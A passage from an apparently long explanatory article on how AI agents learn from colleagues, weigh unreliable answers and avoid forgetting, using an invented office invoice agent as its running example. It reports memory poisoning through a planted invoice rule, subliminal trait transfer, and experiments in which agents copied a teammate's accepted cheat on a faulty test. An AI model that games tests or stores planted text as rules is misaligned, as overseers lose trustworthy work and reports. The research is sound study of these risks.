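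In this version, CML asks after every command whether it was right and treats silence as a yes. This saves satisfied users some effort, but it also counts a user who gives up and closes the window as satisfied.

*Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (Liu, 2021) reports that a later version added flight booking and learned new wordings for details such as places or colours. Liu also describes a similar exchange for facts. When a user asks whether something is true and the chatbot has no answer, it asks the user for a related fact and tries to infer the answer. As with the kitchen light, the user has something to gain from answering. The same would be true if the invented office agent asked about the carbon invoice to the person who ordered the credits, since that person wants the supplier paid.

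### Social cues from a learning robot

An agent can also show what it needs to learn and leave the choice to the teacher. De Greeff and Belpaeme (2015), in *Why Robots Should Be Social*, tested this with a child-like robot whose animated face was projected onto a translucent mask. In each round, a touchscreen showed three animals. The person chose one without saying which and told the robot its category, such as "mammal" or "insect". The robot guessed which animal the person had chosen, found out whether it was right, and adjusted its idea of the category.

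The analysis covered 38 people, who each played 50 rounds. For half of them, the robot began each round by looking at the animal least like anything it had learned and saying something like "I would like to learn this one". These people could still pick any animal.

The robot guessed correctly in 62.6% of rounds when it gave the cue and in 56.6% when it didn't. Earlier simulations had predicted a similar improvement, about 10%, for teachers who always followed the learner's preference. The real teachers followed it in 56.3% of rounds, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

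The cue probably changed what people taught, but 33% is too low a baseline for comparison. Even without the cue, people chose mammals less often than random choice would, so some of them would have picked an unfamiliar animal anyway. Teachers who followed the robot's preference more often were barely more successful (a correlation of 0.09), which makes it less certain that following the cue caused the improvement. Only four of the 19 people who saw the cue named the robot's preference as their reason for choosing animals.

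The benefit was clear only among women. The group that saw the cue had nine women and ten men, so this difference may not hold up in a larger experiment.

An office agent could ask about the one unfamiliar line on an invoice by highlighting it when a colleague already has the invoice open. The colleague could then explain the line or carry on working.

### Interviewing colleagues and studying their work

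A language model can conduct a whole interview. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that documents a company's data by questioning its employees. It starts with a data table's name, its column names and the company's organisation chart. After each reply, it rewrites its description of the table, scores the result out of ten, notes what is missing and decides whether to keep questioning the same person. If somebody mentions a colleague who is likely to know more, the agent questions that colleague next.

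The agent recovered all the facts in 94.9% of 864 simulations. It could piece them together from people who each knew some of them, without reaching the one specialist who had known everything at the start. This would help a company whose specialist has left.

But language models played all the employees, so the simulations provide no evidence about whether real colleagues would find the time to answer. The simulations produced more than 300,000 interactions, about 350 each, but this count includes the agent's own reasoning steps. The agent starts with junior staff to avoid burdening their superiors, which shifts the interruptions to the people who may find it hardest to refuse.

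Even willing experts may be unable to explain what they know. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of advice for people who had never tutored mathematics. One was a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors. Another was a set of steps that GPT-4o wrote after reading how novice and expert tutors had responded to children's mistakes. Participants studied their advice, then responded in writing to five mistakes. Those given GPT-4o's steps came closer to the experts' standard than those given the interview-based method.

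GPT-4o both wrote some of the advice and scored the responses, which could have biased the results in its favour. To check its scoring, the researchers had experienced tutors rate 40 responses. They also found the same pattern with models from other companies.

The result makes it less worrying that people ignore questions beginning with "why", because the experts' handling of particular cases was a better source than their general explanations in this experiment. The invented office agent might learn more by asking the clerk to file three unusual invoices than by asking for the principle behind them. It could also study invoices the clerk has already filed, without asking anything. However, a company's accounting rules are probably easier to put into words than a good tutor's tact, so explanations may be more useful in an office than they were here.

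### Are the labels free?

Liu and colleagues describe labels gathered from users as free, which doesn't fit the rest of their paper. CML limits its questions to avoid annoying users. Liu and colleagues also don't expect an agent to collect much data from the people it talks to, so they want methods that can learn from a few examples. These precautions make sense only if answering questions burdens users.

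The Instagram agent may have used roughly 1,040 hours of people's time, assuming it took ten seconds to read each of its 236,000 questions and another twenty to write each of the 70,000 answers. At $18 an hour, the rate that Cho and colleagues paid their participants, that time would be worth about $18,800. The true figure may be lower, because many people probably never read the question. But the estimate leaves out the paid reviewers and any annoyance at uninvited comments on people's photos, about 166,000 of which brought no answer.

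The Instagram users also learned the full purpose only afterwards. Every question began with "We are a computer science research project", which mentions neither AI nor training. After 48 hours, the researchers sent each person a direct message, whether or not they had replied. They explained that the answers would help an AI agent recognise things in images, and gave an address for anyone who wanted theirs left out. Stanford's ethics board approved the procedure, and the team used only public posts. Even so, people had to ask to withdraw answers they had given without knowing what they were for, and the answers of anyone who missed the message stayed in the training data.

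Participants in the two laboratory-style studies agreed in advance and were paid. Those who taught the robot gave written consent and got £7.50 each, but they wrongly believed the robot was looking at the animals. A program actually gave it a list of each animal's features.

Privacy becomes harder to protect when an agent learns from one person and then talks to another. In an example from Liu's slides, a user tells a chatbot about a trip to Stockholm, and the chatbot asks where that is. Later, it tells a different user that it has heard Stockholm is awesome. That remark is harmless, but the same mechanism could pass on a remark about a supplier's debts or a colleague's illness.

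The clerk in the invented office is at least paid for the time spent answering, but the clerk's deadlines stay the same unless a manager allows for the extra work. An employee may also feel unable to ignore a system the employer installed, whereas an Instagram user can ignore a stranger's question. A manager could also treat the agent's records of who replies and who is right as a performance review.

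If the agent studied past invoices instead, it would interrupt nobody, but the clerk might never find out that it was learning to do part of the clerk's job. The company could deal with much of this before the agent asks its first question by telling staff what the agent stores about them and who can read it, and by counting the time they spend answering as part of their work.

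## Judging whether the answers are right

An agent that asks a question still has to decide whether to believe the reply. It asked because it didn't know the correct answer, so it has nothing to check the reply against. An office clerk, for example, might be guessing, and another software agent might be repeating a mistake it picked up elsewhere.

### Majority votes

The simplest precaution is to ask more than once. Asking the clerk the same question a week later can catch a slip, but the clerk will probably repeat a misunderstanding. Asking several people can catch both kinds of error.

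Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out how much a majority vote improves the answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose three sources are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three sources answer independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (51.2% when all three are right plus 38.4% when exactly two are). If each is right only half the time, voting doesn't change the accuracy, and below that it makes the answers worse.

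Voting can also lower accuracy when one source is much better than the others. In the invented office, the purchasing manager is right 95% of the time, the clerk 90% and the supplier-register agent 55%. If they vote on whether an invoice belongs under "software", the majority is right 93.2% of the time, because the clerk and the register agent sometimes wrongly outvote the manager. The office agent would do better to ask only the manager.

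Weighting the votes by accuracy fixes this. The manager gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, the clerk 9 and the register agent about 1.2. If yes and no are equally likely to begin with, the odds of independent sources multiply, so the clerk and the register agent together have odds of about 11 to 1. The manager's answer still outweighs theirs because its odds are 19 to 1.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

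To weight the votes, the agent has to know how often each source is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this when nobody knows the true answers. They were working on patient records, where different doctors had noted different things about the same patient. Their method goes in circles:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
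2. Compare each source's answers with those guesses, and estimate how often the source gives each answer when a particular category is correct.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, so that better sources count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The second step records what kind of mistakes a source makes as well as how many. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which this overturns the vote. Category 1 covers 20% of the items and category 2 the other 80%. Three sources label one item:

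| Source | Answer | Chance of this answer if 1 is correct | Chance of this answer if 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying along each column, together with how common the category is, gives

- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of category 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three sources chose it. This is low because category 1 is rare and the first two sources often choose it when the correct category is 2.

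With this method, a source that gives the same answers regardless of the truth has no effect on the result. On yes-or-no questions, a source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, if the agent has worked out which it is. But Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if too many of the sources lie, the method can't tell true answers from false ones.

They used it to label word meanings in sentences, with up to 25 paid workers per sentence, for less than half of what the conventional approach with trained annotators had cost. An office with three sources and a few dozen shared questions would get much rougher estimates.

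### Sources that make the same mistakes

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that Dawid and Skene's method assumes the sources' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Three copies of one model can break that assumption by all making the same mistakes. If each copy is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is then also right only 80% of the time. Because the copies always agree, the method would rate them as nearly perfect and could give the clerk a low rating for disagreeing with them.

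Using different models helps less than one might expect because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

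A standard formula converts shared errors into a number of independent votes. For k sources whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items in the main test, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of this gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

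Kohli's models are old, but newer models' errors are at least as correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes carry about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open models brought in more independent evidence, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate on the same test than the original three's.

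A majority vote sometimes rejects a correct answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%.

People's errors appear to be less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. By the formula above, those three models count as 1.2 votes, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would count as 2.1. For the invented office agent, asking a second colleague would therefore probably add more than asking a second and third model.

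### An expert and a cheaper source

Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted answers and using it to measure how accurate the sources are and identify which mistakes they share. An agent can also use trusted answers to learn when it can rely on a cheap source.

*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) gives the example of medical images that a junior doctor can label cheaply and a senior physician can label well. The learner has both doctors label some of the same images and trains a second classifier to predict where their labels will differ. It then sends the images where it expects a difference to the senior physician and the rest to the junior doctor.

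When the second classifier misses a difference between the junior doctor's label and the physician's, the junior doctor's mistake goes into the training data, and collecting more images doesn't remove the bias. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore strictly limit missed differences and accept that the physician will see some images unnecessarily. Their algorithm saves the physician's time if the junior doctor is right about a reasonable share of the borderline cases, but in the worst case it saves none.

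In the invented office, the supplier-register agent might be right about suppliers that sell only one kind of thing but usually wrong about wholesalers, and its average accuracy of 55% wouldn't show the difference. After comparing its answers with the clerk's on a few hundred invoices, the office agent could trust it on the single-product suppliers and ask the clerk about the wholesalers.

*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) shows that a source's refusal to answer can be informative. If people say "I don't know" more often as cases get closer to the line between two categories, a learner can find the line by tracking where refusals increase, even if the answers it does get are unreliable. This works only if the refusals depend on the case. An agent learns nothing about the invoices when a clerk ignores its questions because it is the end of the month,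 so the agent needs to offer "not sure" as an answer and count it separately from silence.

### Judgement calls and deliberate mischief

People give wrong answers because they are tired or lack expertise, and Herde and colleagues also list malice as a cause. People can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. Kohli ran tests on sentence pairs that were each labelled by 100 people, and cites earlier research showing that their disagreement is systematic and not just noise.

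Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every question has one true answer, so it can't represent a disagreement in which both answers are reasonable. Suppose the clerk files a training course with software included under "staff training" and the purchasing manager files it under "software", because one is thinking about tax and the other about budgets. More votes would only show which view is more common among the people asked. Someone with authority over the accounts has to choose, and until then the agent should store both answers rather than an average.

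Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is a well-known target of deliberate mischief. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022 and expected some of the people giving it feedback to be trolls. Its researchers compared ways of filtering out bad feedback. Judging each user over many messages generally worked better than judging each message alone, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. A patient troll could still get around this by giving honest answers for a month and then a false answer to an important question.

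Agents that keep notes are vulnerable to a less noticeable form of the same attack, which security researchers call memory poisoning. An attacker gets a false statement into the agent's memory, and the agent later retrieves it as fact. Research published in 2025 showed that an attacker can do this with only an ordinary user's access. In the invented office, a supplier's invoice might include the false statement that the company has agreed to pay this supplier without purchase orders. If the agent stores that as a rule, the harm comes weeks later, when nobody is looking at the original invoice.

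Voting doesn't help here, because there is only one source and the agent never asked it anything. The agent can at least record who made each statement and treat text inside a document as the sender's claim. If a rule changes who gets paid, the agent should confirm it with a colleague through a channel the sender doesn't control.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Another agent can answer honestly and still pass on something unwanted. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) that established this. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the model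 had before this training. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found that broader misbehaviour could also pass through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary sentences. Their teacher model preferred dolphins and had to paraphrase sentences about other things without changing the meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 when the original sentences insulted dolphins. A reader of the training data would have seen nothing wrong with it. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, dolphins and eagles.

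The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions given to the model. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in its training and in 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

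A trait can stay hidden, which makes that fragility less reassuring. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls down ten generations by training a fresh copy of the same model on numbers from the one before. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teacher to 56% in the first student and 21% in the tenth. When the researchers removed the usual instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements inside the network still showed a shift in the owl direction. The researchers picked two of their three starting models because these produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rate of decay may not be typical.

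*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. It happens through training, so an agent that just saves another agent's answer as a line of text avoids it. If a company let its agents retrain themselves on each other's labels, it would have to test the agent that wrote the labels, because reading the labels isn't enough.

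### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

Agents that share a record of their work can learn from one another without training. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study what happens when the record contains a cheat (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*).

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer needed to pass the test. In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' submissions, and an automatic label usually showed whether the system had accepted each one.

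Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. The table shows what happened in several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
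| An unlabelled cheat, and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

The label "accepted" was wrong here. It came from a check that could not distinguish cheats from solutions, yet the agents gave it more weight than their written instructions and often cited it in their reasoning. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after being told in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

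The habit sometimes carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

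Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates in an ordinary office could be very different. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The finding that seems most likely to hold elsewhere is that a warning worked far better before the system had accepted the cheat than after.

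### When an agent believes its own answers

An agent can also supply its own labels by storing its best guess and later treating it as knowledge. In one of Vaid's experiments, the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier work, and 72 of 84 agents copied it.

The longest-running example is NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010. It read web pages around the clock, extracted facts and used them to learn how to extract more. According to *Never Ending Language Learning* (Mitchell, 2014), it started with a list of categories and relations and about a dozen examples of each. In its first 67 days it collected 242,453 facts, about 74% of them correct. Accuracy fell during the run, from about 90% for facts collected in the first third to 71% in the second and 57% in the last.

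NELL's errors could spread because each wrong fact became a training example for later ones. For example, it classified internet cookies as baked goods. It had read about people deleting their cookies, so when it read about deleting files, it classified files as baked goods too. Mitchell had to correct the cookie error by hand, and NELL's listed inputs include "occasional interaction with human trainers".

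Model collapse is the corresponding problem for models that train on generated text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that when each model trains on the output of the one before, the output becomes less varied, and rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose 1% of the invented company's invoices are for carbon-removal credits, and the agent retrains on 100 invoices that it generated itself. There is a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance that none of them is for carbon-removal credits. If that happens, the next version has no examples of the category to learn from, and the category is permanently lost.

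The main reply is that this happens when generated data replaces real data. Vo and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which mixing the two is the remedy. Outside checks also help. For example, a proof checker can reject a self-play system's false proofs before the model learns from them. NELL had no such check on what it labeled as baked goods. The hypothetical office agent could include the audited invoices in every round of retraining and label its own guesses so that it never counts them as independent confirmation.

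### Tests, outcomes and later corrections

Some checks, such as matching an invoice's total to its purchase order, don't depend on anybody's opinion. But a badly designed test can still give the wrong result. In Vaid's experiments, a faulty test made a cheating answer look right. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The agent can't see these tests, so it can't tailor its answer to them.

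Measured outcomes are harder to dispute, but each one settles only a narrow question. If a payment bounces, the bank details were probably wrong. If it goes through, the cost category could still be wrong, because the bank pays the same amount whatever the category. The absence of a complaint is even weaker evidence. The chatbot CML, which treats silence as agreement, would have counted every misfiled invoice as correct until the audit.

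The audit settles the category, but it comes at the end of the quarter and covers only some invoices. To get the most out of each correction, the agent needs a record of where every label came from. If the auditor moves the carbon invoice to another category, the agent can then find and check the other invoices it filed on the same advice.

Corrections also provide the trusted answers needed to rate the sources, but they accumulate slowly. If the auditor has checked 20 of the clerk's answers and found 18 right, the clerk's true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. That range is too wide to tell whether the clerk or the purchasing manager is the better source.

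## Learning the new task without losing the old ones

Once an agent accepts an answer, it still has to store it, and storing it in a model's weights can make the model worse at tasks it has already learned. Suppose the invented office agent retrained its model only on fifty invoices for carbon-removal credits. All fifty have the same correct label, so the model can reduce its error fastest by giving every invoice that label. It would then probably file the next stationery invoice under carbon credits too.

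This is the simplest form of catastrophic forgetting. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) explain in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* that a neural network stores its knowledge in the combination of its weights, so no skill has its own separate set. Training changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples no longer include stationery invoices, nothing prevents training from changing the weights needed for them.

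Researchers usually call a set of classes learned together a task. They measure forgetting by backward transfer, which averages this difference over all the earlier tasks:

accuracy now − accuracy just after learning the task

If the agent's accuracy fell from 95% to 80% on stationery and from 85% to 76% on software, its backward transfer would be (−15 − 9) / 2 = −12 points.

Real losses can be far larger. *HINT-WAM* (2026) describes robot models that succeeded in 96.55% of attempts at their original tasks. After training only on a new set of tasks, every version fell below 45% on the old ones. Updating more of the model improved performance on the new tasks but caused a greater loss of old skills.

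### Replay, protected weights and add-on parts

The most dependable remedy is replay. The agent keeps a sample of old examples and trains on them together with the new ones, so that training also penalizes mistakes on old tasks. With replay, the best robot model came within 1.5% of its original success rate on the old tasks. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) also reports that replay almost eliminated forgetting in a small language model that turns requests into settings for computer systems. Without replay, the model began leaving out required clauses and inventing settings that don't exist.

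Replay needs old examples, and a company may have deleted them for lack of space or for privacy reasons. Janetzky and colleagues get round this by rebuilding examples from the network itself. Their method starts with images of random noise and adjusts them to minimise

‖ θ − Σ λᵢ gᵢ ‖²

where θ is the network's weights, gᵢ is the gradient for image i (how the network's output would respond to a small change in each weight) and λᵢ is an adjustable multiplier. Training pushes some kinds of network towards a state in which the weights are roughly a sum of such gradients from the training data. Images that reproduce the weights therefore tend to resemble the originals. The theory excludes networks with certain common components. The technique also comes from research on extracting private training data from models, so a company that deletes its old invoices can't assume that a model trained on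 them holds no trace of them.

Another approach is to protect the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving them:

total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Suppose two weights have old values of 0, and the new task's loss is (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)², which is smallest when both are 1. If λ is 2 and the importances are 9 and 0, the total of loss and penalty is smallest at θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 1. The important weight moves only a tenth of the distance, which protects the old task but makes less of the change the new one needs.

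*Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) shows this trade-off in a network that learned to monitor three plant systems in turn. Elastic weight consolidation barely helped, reducing average forgetting from 0.139 to 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. A related method reduced it to 0.005 but learned the third system poorly, and replay had the best average score (0.957 against 0.906). A network trained on all three systems at once should have done best but did worst. Something in the set-up evidently suited that network badly, so the ranking is only suggestive.

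The third remedy adds a separate module of parameters for each task and freezes it after training. In *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026), a language model splits an instruction into steps, and a router sends each step to the module that learned that skill. If no module fits, the robot learns a new one, which can draw on the frozen ones through small connections. Later training can't overwrite the frozen modules, but the system grows with every task. Janetzky and colleagues also point out that such designs usually need to be given the task each input belongs to.

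Combining remedies for forgetting works better than using any one alone. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) measures a memory's half-life, the number of later tasks it takes for accuracy to drop below half its starting level. Plain training gave half-lives of one or two tasks, the best single remedy gave 4 to 11, and the best combination gave 19 to 44. Even with the best combination, an agent that learned one task a week would lose half its initial accuracy on a task within four to ten months.

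### Knowing which task an input belongs to

Liu uses animals to illustrate two versions of the problem. In the first, task-incremental learning, a model learns to name breeds of dog, then kinds of animal, then kinds of fish, and is told which of these each test question is about. In the second, class-incremental learning, the model learns to recognize pigs and cats, then sheep, then chickens and dogs, and has to name any of these animals when tested. Existing methods almost eliminate forgetting when the model is told the task, but an office agent usually has to work out the task itself.

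Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the harder problem into two parts:

P(class) = P(task) × P(class, given the task)

Suppose an agent recognises the right task for 70% of its invoices and, when it does, picks the right category 95% of the time. It files 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, or 66.5%, correctly. Picking the right category every time it recognises the task would raise that only to 70%. Recognising the right task for 90% of invoices instead would raise it to 85.5%.

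The experimental results were close to this example. The table shows results for 100 image classes learned ten at a time. HAT reserves weights for earlier tasks, CSI is a novelty detection method, and DER++ was the best of the replay methods. Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough estimate of how often each system recognised the task.

| System | Accuracy when told the task | Accuracy when not told | Implied task recognition |
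|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 84.0% | 41.1% | 49% |
| DER++ | 84.0% | 53.7% | 64% |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 63.3% | 69% |

HAT forgets almost nothing, but it lost half its accuracy when it had to identify the task on its own. Better novelty detection recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Kim and colleagues proved that a model can't be accurate overall unless it is also good at novelty detection, which means recognising when an input doesn't belong to a given task. A task's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its classes. If a model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, it must give the right task at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for all the other tasks together. We can therefore use these probabilities to tell, for each task, whether the input belongs to it.

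The part of the model that learned stationery must therefore reject transport invoices, which weren't in its training data. A model that only needs to tell pigs from cats could rely on size alone, and would then classify a sheep as a pig, so Kim and colleagues suggest learning as many features of each class as possible, including ones the current task doesn't need. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to inputs that belong to no known task, the inputs that should start the learning loop.

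The theorem assumes that neither classes nor tasks overlap. The training course with software included breaks that assumption, because the invented clerk and purchasing manager file it differently. A class that reappears is less of a problem, since it counts as more data for the task where it first appeared. The theorem also describes a finished model and doesn't provide a way to train one. It bounds the model's loss, which is not quite the same as accuracy. For one older method in the experiments, accuracy rose from 45% to 52% while novelty detection got slightly worse.

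Language models can stop recognizing when a skill applies before they lose the skill. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), models learned several skills in sequence. When training on the third skill had reduced their score on the second to zero, they still scored 77% to 84% on the second if told which skill applied. With further training, telling them stopped helping. A company could easily make use of this, for example by passing on the department code from the purchase order so that the agent doesn't have to guess what kind of invoice it has.

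### Learning from a handful of examples

A conversation with a busy clerk produces one label, or perhaps three, but ordinary training needs hundreds. Sometimes the agent can avoid training. If the hotel robot's vision model already represents faces well, the robot can average the representations of five pictures of David and store the result as the centre of a new class. The network doesn't change, so the robot doesn't forget John, though it will have trouble telling apart two guests who look alike. A language model can also read a new rule and follow it without training.

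To get a single lesson into the weights, an agent can expand it first. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to do this in a system called SEAL:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A training run updates the model on the passage and the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
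4. Reinforcement learning favours the kinds of list that led to the most correct answers.

The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model did on such questions, after learning either one passage or 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
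| With a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With the model's own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare text taught the model almost nothing, so most of the gain came from training on restatements of it. Even with the restatements, the model got more than half the questions wrong, though it could have understood these simple passages with the text in front of it. A fact that fits in a note is better kept there than trained into the model.

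SEAL also learned to choose its own training settings for visual puzzles with only a few examples each. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% without any training. The attempts covered eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a model could solve them with well-chosen settings.

Each list takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, and the test needs questions with known answers, which an office conversation doesn't supply. If the clerk gave the wrong category, expansion would also make the invented agent train on twenty confident restatements of it. SEAL's score on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned later ones. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that rejects or scales down any update that does too much damage.

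### Weights or text

An agent that stores a lesson as text can add a note to its memory, write a skill file (instructions for one kind of job, which the agent loads when that job comes up) or revise the standing instructions it reads every time. These options differ from a weight update in several ways:

| Where the lesson goes | Cost | Capacity | Readable? | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A training run, then tests of old skills | Large, and takes up no context | No | Restore an earlier copy, losing later lessons too |
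| Written memory | Almost nothing to write, a search at each use | Large store, but few notes fit in the context | Yes | Delete the note |
| Skill file | Some writing and a trial | One kind of job per file | Yes | Restore the old version |
| Standing instructions | Little to write, but read on every job | Small | Yes | Restore the old version |

What an agent learns is easier to undo when it is stored in add-on parameters, since people can remove one module and leave the rest. Weight updates can also weaken a model's safety training, which is hard to detect from the agent's performance on the new task.

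Lessons stored as text can also carry over to a new model, which matters to companies because they replace models often. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights built up written stores from feedback, and the stores remained useful when a different model took over. Lessons stored in a model's weights are harder to transfer to its replacement.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best case for changing the weights. An 8-billion-parameter model, the defender, had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted its attacks as the defender improved. While the defender worked through 100 scenarios in five batches, a second processor kept retraining an add-on to the defender's weights, reusing recent attempts from a replay store.

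| Method | Success on later, unseen batches | Forgetting | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| Weight updates, weakest algorithm | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| Weight updates, best algorithm | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The unseen batches are the fairer test, because the final score includes scenarios the model had already practised on. The gap there is still wide, but the text method was a weak baseline that scored below no learning at all, and Fallah and colleagues didn't try distilling the attempts into written rules. An automatic checker also scored every attempt, so the system had a supply of reliable labels that few offices would have. With the weakest algorithm, reusing each attempt for longer improved results up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

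An agent that learns through changes to its written guidance can also forget. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a business agent whose guidance is revised in response to feedback from real use. Over four rounds of revision, the share of old cases it could solve within several attempts fell from 0.857 to 0.7, because new wording brought back old failures. When the system used a form of replay, keeping solved cases and testing each revision on them, the share stayed near 0.84, and the agent handled new cases about as well as before.

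*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) finds through mathematical analysis that lessons in the same context interfere with one another, especially when the tasks are similar, and that a longer context reduces the interference without removing it. A new rule on carbon credits would then be more likely to cause errors in filing solar panels than in filing paper clips. Keeping lessons in separate notes avoids some of this interference, but the agent has to find the right note. Even if the notes are perfect, an agent that finds the right one 70% of the time has roughly the same performance ceiling as in the theorem of Kim and colleagues.

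### A year of nightly training

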